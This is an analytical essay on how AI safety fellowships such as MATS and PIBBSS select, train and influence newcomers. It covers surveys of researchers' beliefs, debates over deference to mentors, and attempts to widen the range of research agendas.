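| A misaligned AI takeover is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 accepted this to some degree | 2 rejected it |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent a catastrophe | 7 emphasised it | 2 were unenthusiastic |
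| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research directions | 6 were in favour | 2 were against |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 was in favour | 3 were against |

At least one interviewee disagreed with each part of the package. Alex Turner argued that language models usually understand what people want from a short request, which undermines the picture of an AI that follows its instructions to a disastrous extreme. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and was more worried about extreme, permanent inequality, at about 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that can't follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions.

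Others criticized the preference for technical work by a small group. Holly Elmore said many in the field had an "elite disruptor mindset" and should have tried to win over the public. She and Richard Ngo also thought people paid too much attention to their individual impact, a criticism of how effective altruists choose careers. Eight of the 17 called the field too insular, and four thought its members followed a few leading figures too readily.

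McLean's caveats limit what the interviews can show. He chose people partly for their diverse opinions, so the 17 probably disagree more than the field does. Nobody from MIRI took part, though many interviewees criticised it. Everyone he approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how many people in the field doubt it. AI has changed a great deal since early 2024, and opinions on whether language models lead to human-level AI may have changed too.

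Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that safety research and work on more powerful AI are mutually exclusive, but wrongly predicted that their community would accept it. A newcomer who wants to fit in could therefore adopt a view that their colleagues don't generally hold. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. McLean's small group leaned the other way, though he asked about campaigning for a pause.

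Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, writing from outside, warn against the same mistake, calling it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism. Their finding that AI ethics and AI safety papers share concerns such as transparency also shows that people with different beliefs can do the same work. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, gave two examples: people in both fields want independent audits, and a model that avoids toxic language is a good test case for controlling what models do. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared only the titles and abstracts of papers, and deliberately left communities and worldviews to anthropologists and sociologists. Two researchers can write nearly identical abstracts about auditing even if one wants to prevent discrimination in hiring and the other wants to prevent extinction.

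### Whether the beliefs come before the program

A cohort can consist mostly of people who think AI could cause human extinction even if the program never changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 out of 2,000 machine learning students believe this. Half of them apply to a fellowship because they read the forums where it advertises, but only 5 percent of the other 1,800 do. The program accepts 20 percent of the believers who apply and 10 percent of the other applicants, because believers write better answers to questions about risk. The cohort then has 20 believers and 9 others, so the share of believers has risen from 10 percent of the students to 69 percent of the cohort before the first seminar.

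If the program then persuades three of the nine, the share rises to 79 percent. Advertising and admission together have added 59 percentage points, and teaching has added 10. The figures are invented, and the true ones could be quite different, but the example shows why a survey of graduates alone would give little information about the program's influence.

In 2023, MATS reported that it recruited mostly through the community and wanted applicants who were already motivated by the risk, which fits this pattern. Concern about the danger of AI is also common among people who have never taken part in a fellowship. McLean cites a survey of 2,704 machine learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports from inside Silicon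 Valley's AI circles, writes that some AI researchers think their own technology might kill everyone.

The belief that AI is near may set the community apart more clearly. McLean's figures from April 2024 include a median date for human-level AI of 2047 in a survey of 1,714 people, and 2031 on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The two questions may have defined human-level AI differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that newcomers could pick up urgency from the community even if they already worried about AI.

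The right fix depends on whether programs select people who already hold a worldview or persuade participants to adopt it. If programs mostly select, adding a skeptical speaker to the seminars would do little, and advertising in biology or law departments would do more. Programs that only select still affect the field, because they give training, contacts and jobs to people who already share one set of beliefs and turn away others who might have questioned it.

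### Whether a shared premise is a fault

A field that exists to prevent something will mostly attract people who think it could happen. People training in earthquake engineering all believe in earthquakes, for example, and nobody considers that a problem. The comparison is imperfect because earthquakes leave records, while no AI system has ever taken control from humanity. AI safety researchers have to rely on arguments and on how weaker systems behave, so they could more easily all be wrong in the same way.

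How much fellows need to agree depends on what the field is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under this definition, a fellow who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety even if they dismiss the risk of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. Wang shows that the meaning of safety can also vary widely in policy. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights treated discrimination as a safety issue, while the Californian bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other.

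Even a field that deals only with catastrophes needs its members to agree on very little. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, like the median machine learning researcher in the survey, has reason to work on preventing it. That person doesn't have to expect human-level AI within five years, prefer technical research to regulation, or choose a career by estimated impact. If nearly all fellows leave a program with those views too, the field's purpose doesn't explain why.

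The shared premise does the most harm when evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in research on scheming. Critics who compared this work with the ape-language experiments pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers and belonged to a community that had long argued that human-level AI was near.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and document how they tried to break their own results, so that people outside the community can challenge those results. Fellows could do this without giving up any belief, but it would require someone who doesn't share their beliefs to look at the same evidence. Programs that recruit mostly through their own community will have few such people at hand.

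## Whether fellows form views of their own

Two fellows can leave a program equally worried that people will lose control of AI, though only one has weighed the arguments and formed her own view. The other is deferring to his mentor without judging the reasons himself. Newcomers also learn a craft from mentors, rely on specialists' knowledge and take jobs on other people's projects, which critics sometimes mistake for deference.

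### What a fellow takes from a mentor

A single fellow may do all four. Rocket and colleagues quote one from winter 2023-24 who found their mentor's advice on research directions consistently good and added, "I would have done waaaaay less valuable research on my own." The fellow was also amazed at how much engineering they had learned from one of the mentor's collaborators.

Fellows can check the engineering skills they learn, because a training run either works or crashes, and they keep those skills even if their mentor is wrong about everything else.

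A fellow who follows a mentor's advice on research directions may be trusting a specialist. The fellow hasn't judged the reasons for the advice, but can have good grounds for trusting the mentor. If a mentor predicts that an experiment will fail, the fellow finds out within days whether the mentor was right, and after a few weeks knows roughly how reliable such predictions are.

The fellow may also have taken the position simply as a job. People can write good software for a project without ever considering its value or believing anything about AI.

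The fellow would be deferring if they also came to believe that this research makes a catastrophe less likely only because the mentor was confident that it does. Nobody has a track record of predicting which research prevents AI catastrophes. The fellow's remark is ambiguous because "valuable" could mean that the results were easier to publish, which the fellow could check, or that they would do more to reduce the danger, which the fellow may have judged by the mentor's standards.

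Asking fellows why their project matters would help show how they rely on their mentors. A fellow who is just doing a job might say that the mentor knows the reason. One who trusts the mentor as a specialist could say how often the mentor had been right about similar questions. A deferring fellow would present the mentor's conclusion as their own and struggle to say what would count against it.

### MATS's answer, and an earlier letter

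Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied to critics who thought programs like MATS were growing the field too fast. One of their fears was that newcomers would fill it with "naive or overly deferent viewpoints". Kidd cited the opposing seminar speakers, the mixed housing and the written research plans, but gave no evidence on whether these measures made fellows more independent.

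MATS later changed one safeguard from that period. In a comment under *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS said its support staff were separate from the people who evaluated fellows, so fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to a mentor. By the following winter, research managers had largely replaced these staff, and, as Rocket and colleagues describe, the managers wrote reports for mentors. Fellows valued the managers, and one said theirs gave them space to question the direction of their work. MATS planned to share information only with fellows' consent, but a fellow who doubted the mentor's whole approach still had to wonder whether the mentor, who would help decide on the extension, would hear about it.

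Earlier in 2023, a software engineer argued in an open letter to the MATS organisers that the program taught too little about how to judge research. The engineer thought this mattered especially in AI safety because the field has no settled theories or methods. Researchers at a large company can follow their team's agenda, but independent researchers have to choose their own. University students learn good judgement from their advisers over several years, the engineer wrote, while MATS fellows have only a few months, and what they learn depends on how good their mentor's judgement is. The engineer found hardly anything on the subject in the previous cohort's seminars except a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing, and asked for seminars on the philosophy and methods of science.

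One reader replied that engineering already teaches people to think concretely, and that quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong. Quick experiments do this only if researchers choose ones that could show their approach is wrong, which interpretability researchers were slow to do with sparse autoencoders. MATS replied that it had run several workshops on research strategy the previous winter, and that mentors had the final say on parts of the curriculum. The mentors' control somewhat supports the letter, since a fellow whose mentor neglects research strategy would have to learn about it elsewhere.

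The letter discouraged fellows from inventing many new theories of alignment, and said that five to seven conceptual approaches were enough for a field short of time and people. So someone can want newcomers to judge for themselves and still want them to work on only a few agendas. Conversely, a program could have fellows working on twenty agendas, with each fellow repeating a different mentor's opinions.

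### Whether beginners should defer at first

A commenter on Kidd's answer pointed out that the worry that newcomers are naive conflicts with the worry that they defer too much. In the commenter's view, newcomers often have naive opinions because they learn from other newcomers instead of experienced people. The commenter thought that discouraging deference did more harm than good, and that beginners should start by learning from mentors who want to teach. MATS had listed fellows' frequent contact with their peers as one of its safeguards, but on this view that contact is one way bad ideas spread.

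MATS replied that if nobody learned how experts think, the field would fill with overconfident beginners who repeated one another's basic mistakes, but that if everybody stopped there, the field would get stuck in its current ideas. To avoid both problems, MATS chose fellows partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's way of thinking, then encouraged them to question it with their peers.

Whether a group of fellows does better by judging independently or by copying a mentor depends on how much the fellows already know. Suppose mentors are right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions on strategy, and fellows who judge for themselves are right about 60 percent. Each fellow does better individually by copying a mentor. But if 21 fellows judge independently and vote, the majority is right 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they all copy the same mentor. If fellows are right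 only 52 percent of the time, their majority is right 57 percent of the time, so the group does better by copying the mentor.

Real fellows read many of the same articles and would make some of the same mistakes, so voting would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Still, deferring to a mentor can be both sensible for a newcomer and bad for the field. Newcomers can avoid much of this conflict by acting on a mentor's judgement while telling other people which opinions are their own, so that the field doesn't mistake one mentor's opinion for many separate ones.

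### The opposite complaint

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, complained that fellows knew too little of the community's thinking. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that half of the fellows finishing a recent program "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". He said they lost interest when he tried to discuss AI strategy. He thought they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows but would contribute less to the field.

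Ryan Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He cited better scores on coding tests, better ratings from mentors, and an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Habryka answered that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if the program had become a prestigious route to well-paid jobs, because it would attract more people who had learned to look like good candidates. He guessed that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill, and Kidd largely agreed.

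Kidd also said he would bet that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier, which he considered a good thing. He and Habryka agreed about much of what had changed but disagreed about whether the field had lost anything.

Simon Lermen, a fellow in the summers of 2023 and 2025, took a position between them. Some people he had met in the later cohort seemed unconcerned about existential risk or had never really thought about it, but he believed that most were very concerned. He had also polled fellows about a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a significant minority seemed to have preordered it, which he took as a fairly good sign of serious interest. But ordering the book doesn't show that a fellow can explain its argument, and fellows who already know the argument well may not need the book.

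None of the three produced a survey that could settle the question. Kidd helps run the program, and Habryka was thinking partly of whom he would hire, so each was judging fellows by what he needed from them. In summer 2023, mentors rated their fellows' motivation to achieve good outcomes from AI at 8.9 out of 10 on average, but by the following winter MATS published ratings of only four kinds of research ability. Motivation ratings for 2025 would help show whether fellows had changed.

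Some commenters doubted that concern about extinction was the right thing to look for. A MATS mentor was more interested in people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works, and thought that concern about existential risk was only sometimes a sign of this. Another commenter argued that people can build useful tools for alignment research without believing in the danger. Someone replied that a person who doesn't care about the danger could earn more by making AI more powerful, and that once a short program ends, it can influence its fellows only through their own motivation.

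### What the program taught about strategy

The program taught strategy in several ways over these years, and attendance was a problem throughout. In summer 2023, new fellows took Alignment 201, a course on AI alignment from the makers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, before starting their research. By MATS's count, about a quarter attended none of the four discussion sessions, and about 15 percent attended all four. Some mentors had told their fellows to give the course low priority.

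MATS replaced Alignment 201 the next winter. Rocket and colleagues explain that Alignment 201 suited remote learners with limited time and varied interests, while MATS had its fellows in one place for ten weeks. The new series had seven weekly discussions, each with its own reading list, which covered how human-level AI will arise, whether the world is vulnerable to it, how hard alignment is, how to prioritise safety research, what the leading companies are doing, which government measures would help, and what a good future would look like. A fellow could have argued that the world isn't very vulnerable, so the series left room for some scepticism.

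Fellows could opt out of these discussions, and the median fellow attended four of the seven. Fifty-one percent of fellows would have preferred fewer sessions, and another 6 percent wanted many fewer. One fellow complained that the sessions were too basic for people who already read LessWrong. Another said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached.

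For the next program, MATS planned to move more of the sessions to the start and let fellows opt in instead. It wanted to avoid taking time from fellows who were unlikely to benefit. That was reasonable for those who already knew the material, but people who have never thought about why AI might be dangerous are also unlikely to sign up for a reading group on it, so the change may have contributed to what Habryka noticed. By late 2025, Kidd said that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, that fellows had generally been less interested in them than in the seminars, and that staff were looking for a better format.

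Fellows still had to explain in their research plans which danger their project addressed, and the marks from winter 2023-24 are the closest thing to a test of Habryka's claim. The median fellow scored 15 out of 20 for explaining the danger and 32 out of 40 for explaining how the project would help. This suggests most fellows in that cohort could give a reasonable account of a danger. But they had help writing their plans from a workshop and office hours, former fellows marked the plans, and Habryka was talking about a later and larger cohort.

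### What fellows said they gained

Fellows in the same cohort rated themselves from 1 to 10 on four aspects of research ability at the start and end of the program.

| Ability | What a 10 meant | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A researcher at any major alignment organisation would consider you fluent in its agenda | +1.93 |
| Depth | Your technical skills are world class | +1.53 |
| Research taste | You could lead a research team | +1.35 |
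| Theory of change | You understand many of the forces behind AI development, and this informs your research | +1.25 |

The gains are respectable for ten weeks, but MATS didn't ask rejected applicants the same questions, and they might also have improved over the winter. Some fellows' ratings fell. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows may have used the scale differently the second time, when they couldn't see their earlier answers, or may have realised how little they had known. A fellow who learned a lot could therefore get a lower score.

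The ratings are also a poor measure of independent thinking. Fellows gained most in breadth, which measures how well they can describe other people's agendas, and a fellow who deferred completely to others could still get the top rating. They gained least in theory of change, the rating that comes closest to measuring whether they had thought through the reasons for their work. Even there, a fellow who had adopted the mentor's theory could honestly claim a strong understanding.

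Mentors' ratings don't show whether fellows form views of their own. Halfway through the program, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.0 for theory of change, but a mentor is likely to be impressed by a fellow who explains the project as the mentor would.

### How both complaints could be true

The worry about deference and Habryka's complaint sound incompatible, because one suggests that fellows absorb too much of the community's thinking and the other that they absorb too little. But a fellow who accepts that AI is dangerous because the mentor says so will often be unable to explain why, and both complaints are true of that fellow. Here is an invented cohort of 100:

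| | Can explain why AI might be an existential risk | Can't explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about it | 40 | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 10 | 15 |

Half of this cohort can't explain the risk, as Habryka said. Three quarters are very concerned, which fits Lermen's impression. Nearly half of those who are concerned can't say why, as someone worried about deference would predict. Only Kidd's denial would be wrong, and it would be right if the top row had 15 instead of 35.

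The critics may also have been describing different cohorts. In 2023, MATS recruited mainly through the community's own forums and expected applicants to know the basic arguments already. By 2025, it had far more applicants, and many mentors cared most about engineering skill. One commenter suggested that people who had been interested in AI safety for years had mostly attended the early programs, so later and larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. If so, the worry that fellows had already absorbed the community's thinking could have been fair in 2023 and out of date by 2025.

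Critics also differ in whom they compare fellows with. Habryka compared them with members of the early cohorts, while outside critics are more likely to compare them with ordinary machine learning researchers. A fellow who has read a few articles and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent might look badly informed to Habryka and credulous to an outsider.

Teaching less strategy doesn't necessarily make fellows more independent, either. People who know little about strategy still have to choose what to work on, and the easiest way is to follow someone who seems to know. One commenter had criticised the winter 2023-24 program at the time for its many mechanistic interpretability projects. The commenter wrote that if the program had kept sending strong engineers into that agenda without the skills to judge its usefulness, those engineers would have deferred to a few senior researchers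 and the field would be worse off.

### A survey that could test the complaints

Lermen proposed that MATS test applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why training might lead a system to seek power. He also suggested asking them to summarise a leading thinker's views from memory. Either test would show who knew the arguments, but deferent applicants would do as well on the summary as independent ones, and applicants could prepare for both tests.

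A survey of beliefs before and after the program would be more informative. It could ask fellows, rejected applicants and mentors to:

- estimate the chance that AI will match human researchers within ten years, and the chance that it will cause a catastrophe;
- give both estimates twice, first from their own reasoning and then after allowing for the opinions of people they respect;
- write down, without notes or an AI assistant, the best argument that AI could cause a catastrophe and the best argument against it.

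The markers would not know which written arguments came from fellows, and some should come from outside the AI safety community. A sceptic who explains well why AI might be dangerous should score as highly as someone who believes it is.

Narrowly rejected applicants would again be the comparison group. If the fellows' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 20 to 32 percent while the rejected applicants' rose from 18 to 25 percent, the program would account for about 5 points of the fellows' 12-point increase.

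The mentors' answers would show whether fellows moved towards their own mentor. Suppose a fellow's estimate rises from 10 to 25 percent, their mentor says 30 percent, and the other mentors average 20 percent. The fellow has moved 15 points closer to their own mentor but only 5 points closer to the others. If this were typical of the cohort, mentors would be influencing their fellows' beliefs. That influence could still come from good arguments, so distinguishing persuasion from deference would require the written answers.

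The survey would have to be fairly large. If the changes in people's estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points would require about 100 people in each group, and a difference of 5 points would require nearly 400. A cohort of 120 fellows, the size of MATS's summer 2026 run, would be enough to detect only a large effect. Detecting smaller effects would require asking several cohorts the same questions, which would also show whether newer fellows know less than earlier ones.

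An independent organisation should collect the answers and give MATS only the totals, so that fellows can be sure their answers won't affect their chances of an extension. It would also have to contact the rejected applicants and probably pay them, since otherwise most replies would come from people still interested in AI safety.

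## Attempts to widen the range of research on offer

A fellow with independent views still needs a program that offers the work they want to do. Organisers have tried to widen the choice of research by changing the mix of agendas within a large program, running separate programs focused on other disciplines or neglected agendas, and helping people start their own agendas.

### Changing the mix inside MATS

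Ryan Kidd chose the mentors himself for the second MATS program, in 2022, which had 30 fellows. He told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him, along with some who worked in the same Berkeley offices. When MATS got the money for 60 fellows, he decided that choosing mentors this way was far too arbitrary, because a young field's early emphases can shape it for a long time. MATS eventually had its panel of advisers rate mentors instead.

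A panel tends to favour what its members already value, so for Winter 2024-25 MATS tried to add variety when choosing among mentor applicants rated between 5 and 7 out of 10. It said this was partly to counter biases that might remain in its choice of advisers. It also considered variety when it added mentors late, after some mentors had taken fewer fellows than it had offered them.

For summer 2026, 275 researchers applied to be MATS mentors, and 30 advisers reviewed the applications. According to Kidd, MATS accepted the top 10 percent outright and rejected the bottom 40 percent. Among the middle 50 percent, it judged returning mentors by their ratings from fellows and staff. For new mentors, staff listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, added people who worked on them, and filled the remaining places on merit. Kidd said about half of all accepted mentors came from this middle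 group. The share may have been higher, since MATS counted 100 mentors that summer and the top 10 percent of applicants was only about 27 people.

Kidd's case for this is that agendas that each look marginal can together make up a large part of a portfolio; his example was 20 "moonshot bets". But an agenda can only get a boost if someone on the staff has heard of it and thinks it is worth writing down.

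MATS took longer to add governance research, though it had wanted governance mentors since the winter of 2022-23. For summer 2023 it approached seven researchers, and only one was interested. It then approached 25 more, of whom seven were interested, and it had four governance mentors in summer 2024. MATS attributed the difficulty partly to other fellowships, including ERA, which were already using most of the available supervisors. It also said that some policy researchers may have avoided a program with "alignment" in its name and ties to Berkeley's rationalists.

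The shortage of governance mentors didn't last. Fifteen governance researchers applied to mentor in Winter 2024-25, and the program that starts in January 2027 has 11 governance streams. A program that finds no mentors for an agenda one year may find plenty two years later if it keeps asking. But governance could draw on a large supply of researchers outside AI safety, which agent foundations doesn't have.

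### How much room the new tracks have

MATS first ran its Biosecurity track and its Founding and Field-Building track in autumn 2026. It doesn't publish the number of places in each track, but its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 different streams for January 2027, 17 of them under more than one track.

| Track | Streams | Streams in no other track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 21 |
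| Policy and Governance | 11 | 8 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 2 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 6 | 3 |
| Theory | 6 | 2 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 4 | 1 |
| Systems Security | 4 | 2 |

The two new tracks together have 15 streams, a little over a quarter of the total. If each stream took one or two fellows, the tracks would fill 15 to 30 places in a cohort of 120. That would be a substantial addition, given that the whole governance track had eight fellows in Winter 2024-25.

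However, only five of the 15 streams appear in no other track. Seven of the nine biosecurity streams are also in the Empirical track, which MATS describes as hands-on research using machine learning experiments. These streams let fellows work on another danger, but they probably attract many of the same applicants and teach many of the same skills. Four of the six Theory streams are also in the Empirical track. Only the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo, a researcher who has also worked on AI governance, have streams in Theory alone.

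Adding governance fellows needn't cost more money. For the January program, MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing and non-technical fellows up to $8,000, so over 12 weeks a governance fellow could cost about $22,000 less than a technical one. The greater drawback is that each governance fellow takes a place that someone on another agenda could have had.

### Starting from another discipline

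The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. It builds on what fellows already know, on the idea that a biologist or philosopher may recognise problems that a machine learning researcher would miss.

Its first run, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. The others were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. All spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the 12-week program began, because many had hardly encountered the subject.

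The projects were unlike most of those at MATS. Nora and Dusan, who ran the 2023 fellowship, list one by Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. He tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. Gabriel Weil designed liability rules that would make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure.

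In its review of the first year, PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress and that the program had significantly changed the path of 12. Of the 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These are the opinions of people who ran or took part in the program, and there was no comparison group. The organisers had worried beforehand that people from such varied fields wouldn't stay with AI safety, but they saw no sign of this in the first year.

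They were frank about what went wrong:

- Fellows wrote up too little of their work by the end, partly because academic habits led them to aim for full papers over quicker posts.
- Fellows who wanted to apply their ideas to current AI systems often knew too little machine learning, and the program hadn't taught them enough.
- Few legal or political theorists applied.

The next year's organisers asked each fellow for three written reports, ended with a public symposium, and recruited people with about three more years of research experience on average. They thought the research output was considerably better than the previous year's. The program had 18 fellows and took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to run. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only when they were excited by the project and confident in the person. They believed this had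 worked. It matters for neglected agendas because fellows can work on them even when no mentor is available.

Over time, the fellowship moved closer to the rest of the field. In 2024, PIBBSS reported more engagement with present-day machine learning, better integration with the AI safety community, and more work ready for publication. Six of that year's 12 projects studied language models. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, worked on sparse autoencoders and found that their latents tend to activate together rather than independently. One mentor praised a result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". This was solid work that helped fellows join the field, but they could have done much of it at MATS. The organisers seem to have noticed, since they planned a better balance of research directions for the following year.

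Fellows can also go on to influence the programs. Nischal Mainali, a 2023 fellow, applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models, and he is now one of two mentors leading a MATS stream in the January 2027 program. He is only one case, but he is evidence that an outsider can become a mentor, which critics who think programs mostly reproduce their own mentors should take into account.

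PIBBSS is still small, with more than 73 alumni since 2022, while MATS has more than 500. It pays fellows in Cape Town $3,000 a month, less than half the MATS stipend, though both programs provide housing. It also cut its closing retreat in 2024 to save money, a decision it regretted.

As a grantmaker, Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he describes most of its work as "blue sky" research, some of which has a low chance of success. He thinks this research could be critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than he expects, or if very powerful AI takes longer to arrive. He still considered the MATS portfolio better overall. His reasoning fits the models of divided labour, in which it is worth having a small group work on an unlikely approach if that approach could succeed where the main one fails.

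### Programs for neglected agendas

Other organisers concentrate on particular agendas. Iliad, the group behind the alignment theory conference of the same name, first ran a research residency with PrincInt, then replaced it in 2026 with a taught course and a three-month mentored fellowship. Iliad selects course participants for their ability in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. The course covers agent foundations and learning theory, as well as interpretability, scalable oversight and debate, and participants can use it as a route into the fellowship. Teaching people first should reduce the gap in background that was a problem at PIBBSS. The first fellowship ended only in August 2026, so it is too early to know where its fellows will work.

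Dovetail, Alex Altair's small team, works on agent foundations. A team this small can take on questions that employers don't hire for, but Altair found it much easier to take people he already knew. A program can therefore widen the range of research while recruiting from a narrow circle of people.

AI Safety Camp, another program where newcomers work on projects under a research lead, requires less commitment from mentors than MATS does. Kidd told Haimes that many MATS fellows had mentored there, either during their own program or just after an extension. This gives the fellows useful practice and the camp more mentors, but some of the camp's topics then come from people MATS has just trained.

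Kidd also gives other programs the names of researchers who were good enough to mentor at MATS but didn't get a place. He put the number of researchers at 100 to 150 and said he had shared their names for two or three years. An agenda that MATS turns away may therefore survive elsewhere, but several programs then choose from a list that MATS's advisers have already sorted.

ERA made the simplest change by moving most of its places to governance, including technical governance, which develops tools to enforce rules on AI. In 2024, roughly two thirds of its fellows were due to work in these areas, and by summer 2026 the figure was 17 out of 24. MATS said in 2024 that it would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors if ERA disappeared. The two programs had in effect divided the work, but this only helps agendas that at least one program covers.

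### Helping people start their own agendas

Most of these programs depend on willing supervisors who already have an agenda. An agenda incubator instead supports people while they develop their own. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd calls for more incubators like Refine, which the AI company Conjecture ran, and the residency that PIBBSS and Iliad organised. He also wants more research programs like "Neglected Approaches" at AE Studio, a technology company, and more prizes for new ideas.

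Kidd disagrees with people who think the field lacks good ideas, but argues that if they are right, the field should fund many long shots and expect a few to succeed. He also points out that most clever people work outside AI safety. He makes a case for trying incubators, but gives no results from Refine or "Neglected Approaches" to show that they work.

Results from a single cohort would be weak evidence in any case. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 20 chance of producing an important new agenda. An incubator with five participants would then have a 77 percent chance of producing none, and it would need about 45 participants for a 90 percent chance of producing at least one. Organisers and funders who judge an incubator by its first few participants will probably close it even if its approach is sound.

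MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* claims that the field has more promising ideas than managers to champion them, and more money than it can put to use. MATS's new founding track therefore helps people build organisations more than it helps them develop theories. Fellows in different streams might organise events on the welfare of AI systems, find staff for other groups, or start companies that check whether AI is trustworthy. Many have more freedom than research fellows, and in one stream they spend the first week or two deciding what to do.

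The track's first run began on 28 September 2026, so it has no results yet. MATS alumni had already started many organisations without it. MATS reported in 2026 that 10 percent of its alumni had co-founded active AI safety startups and that alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives, but it didn't say how many of these pursued an agenda nobody else was working on.

New organisations are also expensive compared with fellowships. In 2024, one commenter estimated that $300,000 would pay for a team of three, including computing, for nine months. MATS said that the figure was reasonable but on the low side, and that many alumni were finding it hard to raise money. If MATS is right that funding is now plentiful, this obstacle has shrunk considerably in two years.

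Oliver Habryka, of Lightcone Infrastructure, thought that encouraging young people to found organisations would do little good and might do harm. He expected most of them to build vaguely safety-related training environments, in which AI systems practise tasks, and sell them to the large AI companies. Ordinary startups learn from their customers whether they are useful, but customers can't tell a safety organisation whether it is reducing the danger, so its founders need to understand the problem themselves. Habryka wanted them to demonstrate that understanding by publishing their thinking.

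Kidd replied that he knew of only two startups of the kind Habryka feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Despite these doubts, Habryka is listed as a mentor for the founding track in January 2027.

### What widening the range can cost

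Diversity rules lower mentor quality at MATS less than critics fear. If a place goes to a mentor with an average rating of 5.6 who works on a neglected agenda, the program loses the best applicant still waiting, who might average 6.8. It doesn't lose a mentor rated 9, because it has already accepted that person. A low rating can also reflect advisers' doubts about the research direction rather than about how well the person supervises. And MATS now rejects at least 100 mentors whom it considers good enough, so it can accept a wider variety without lowering its standards.

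In separate programs, the more common difficulty is that the mentor and fellow have different training. One PIBBSS mentor said in 2023 that meetings consisted mostly of the fellow reporting findings and the mentor encouraging him. That suits an experienced researcher, but PIBBSS found that people with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. Programs that recruit from other disciplines may therefore have to exclude most beginners.

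Fellows who work on neglected agendas may also find no job afterwards. This is less of a problem for PIBBSS, whose fellows often have careers in their own disciplines. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a 2024 fellow who works on the mathematics of learning, was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Another fellow, Agustín Martínez Suñé, was offered a postdoctoral post as a result of the fellowship. PrincInt has also created jobs itself, offering two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for research on the mathematical foundations of AI.

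These posts are few, and other alumni have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Organisers can reasonably count such moves as successes, but if the biologists who made them now do the same work as their colleagues, the field has gained people without a new approach. PIBBSS hasn't published how many alumni still use ideas from their original discipline, which would be the best test of whether it achieves its purpose.

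A harder problem is that established researchers decide which new ideas look promising. Kidd said MATS had built its panel from the kind of experts whom Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, would consult, and that the funder liked the system and gave more money over time. Haimes saw this as a possible warning sign. Kidd replied that MATS doesn't consult Coefficient Giving on its choice of mentors, and that the funder trusts the process. This answers the suspicion that the funder picks the mentors, but both MATS and the funder may still turn down a researcher whom those experts consider misguided.

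Kidd said that other funders try to fill the gaps Coefficient Giving leaves but struggle to find anything worthwhile there. He took this as a sign that Coefficient Giving covers the field thoroughly, though he also believes that many good projects go unfunded. It could equally mean that the other funders share its standards. MATS's main safeguards against narrowing are its discretion over applicants with middling ratings and the extra attention it gives to specialists in neglected areas. Those specialists are established researchers, so the safeguards help unpopular agendas more than new ones.

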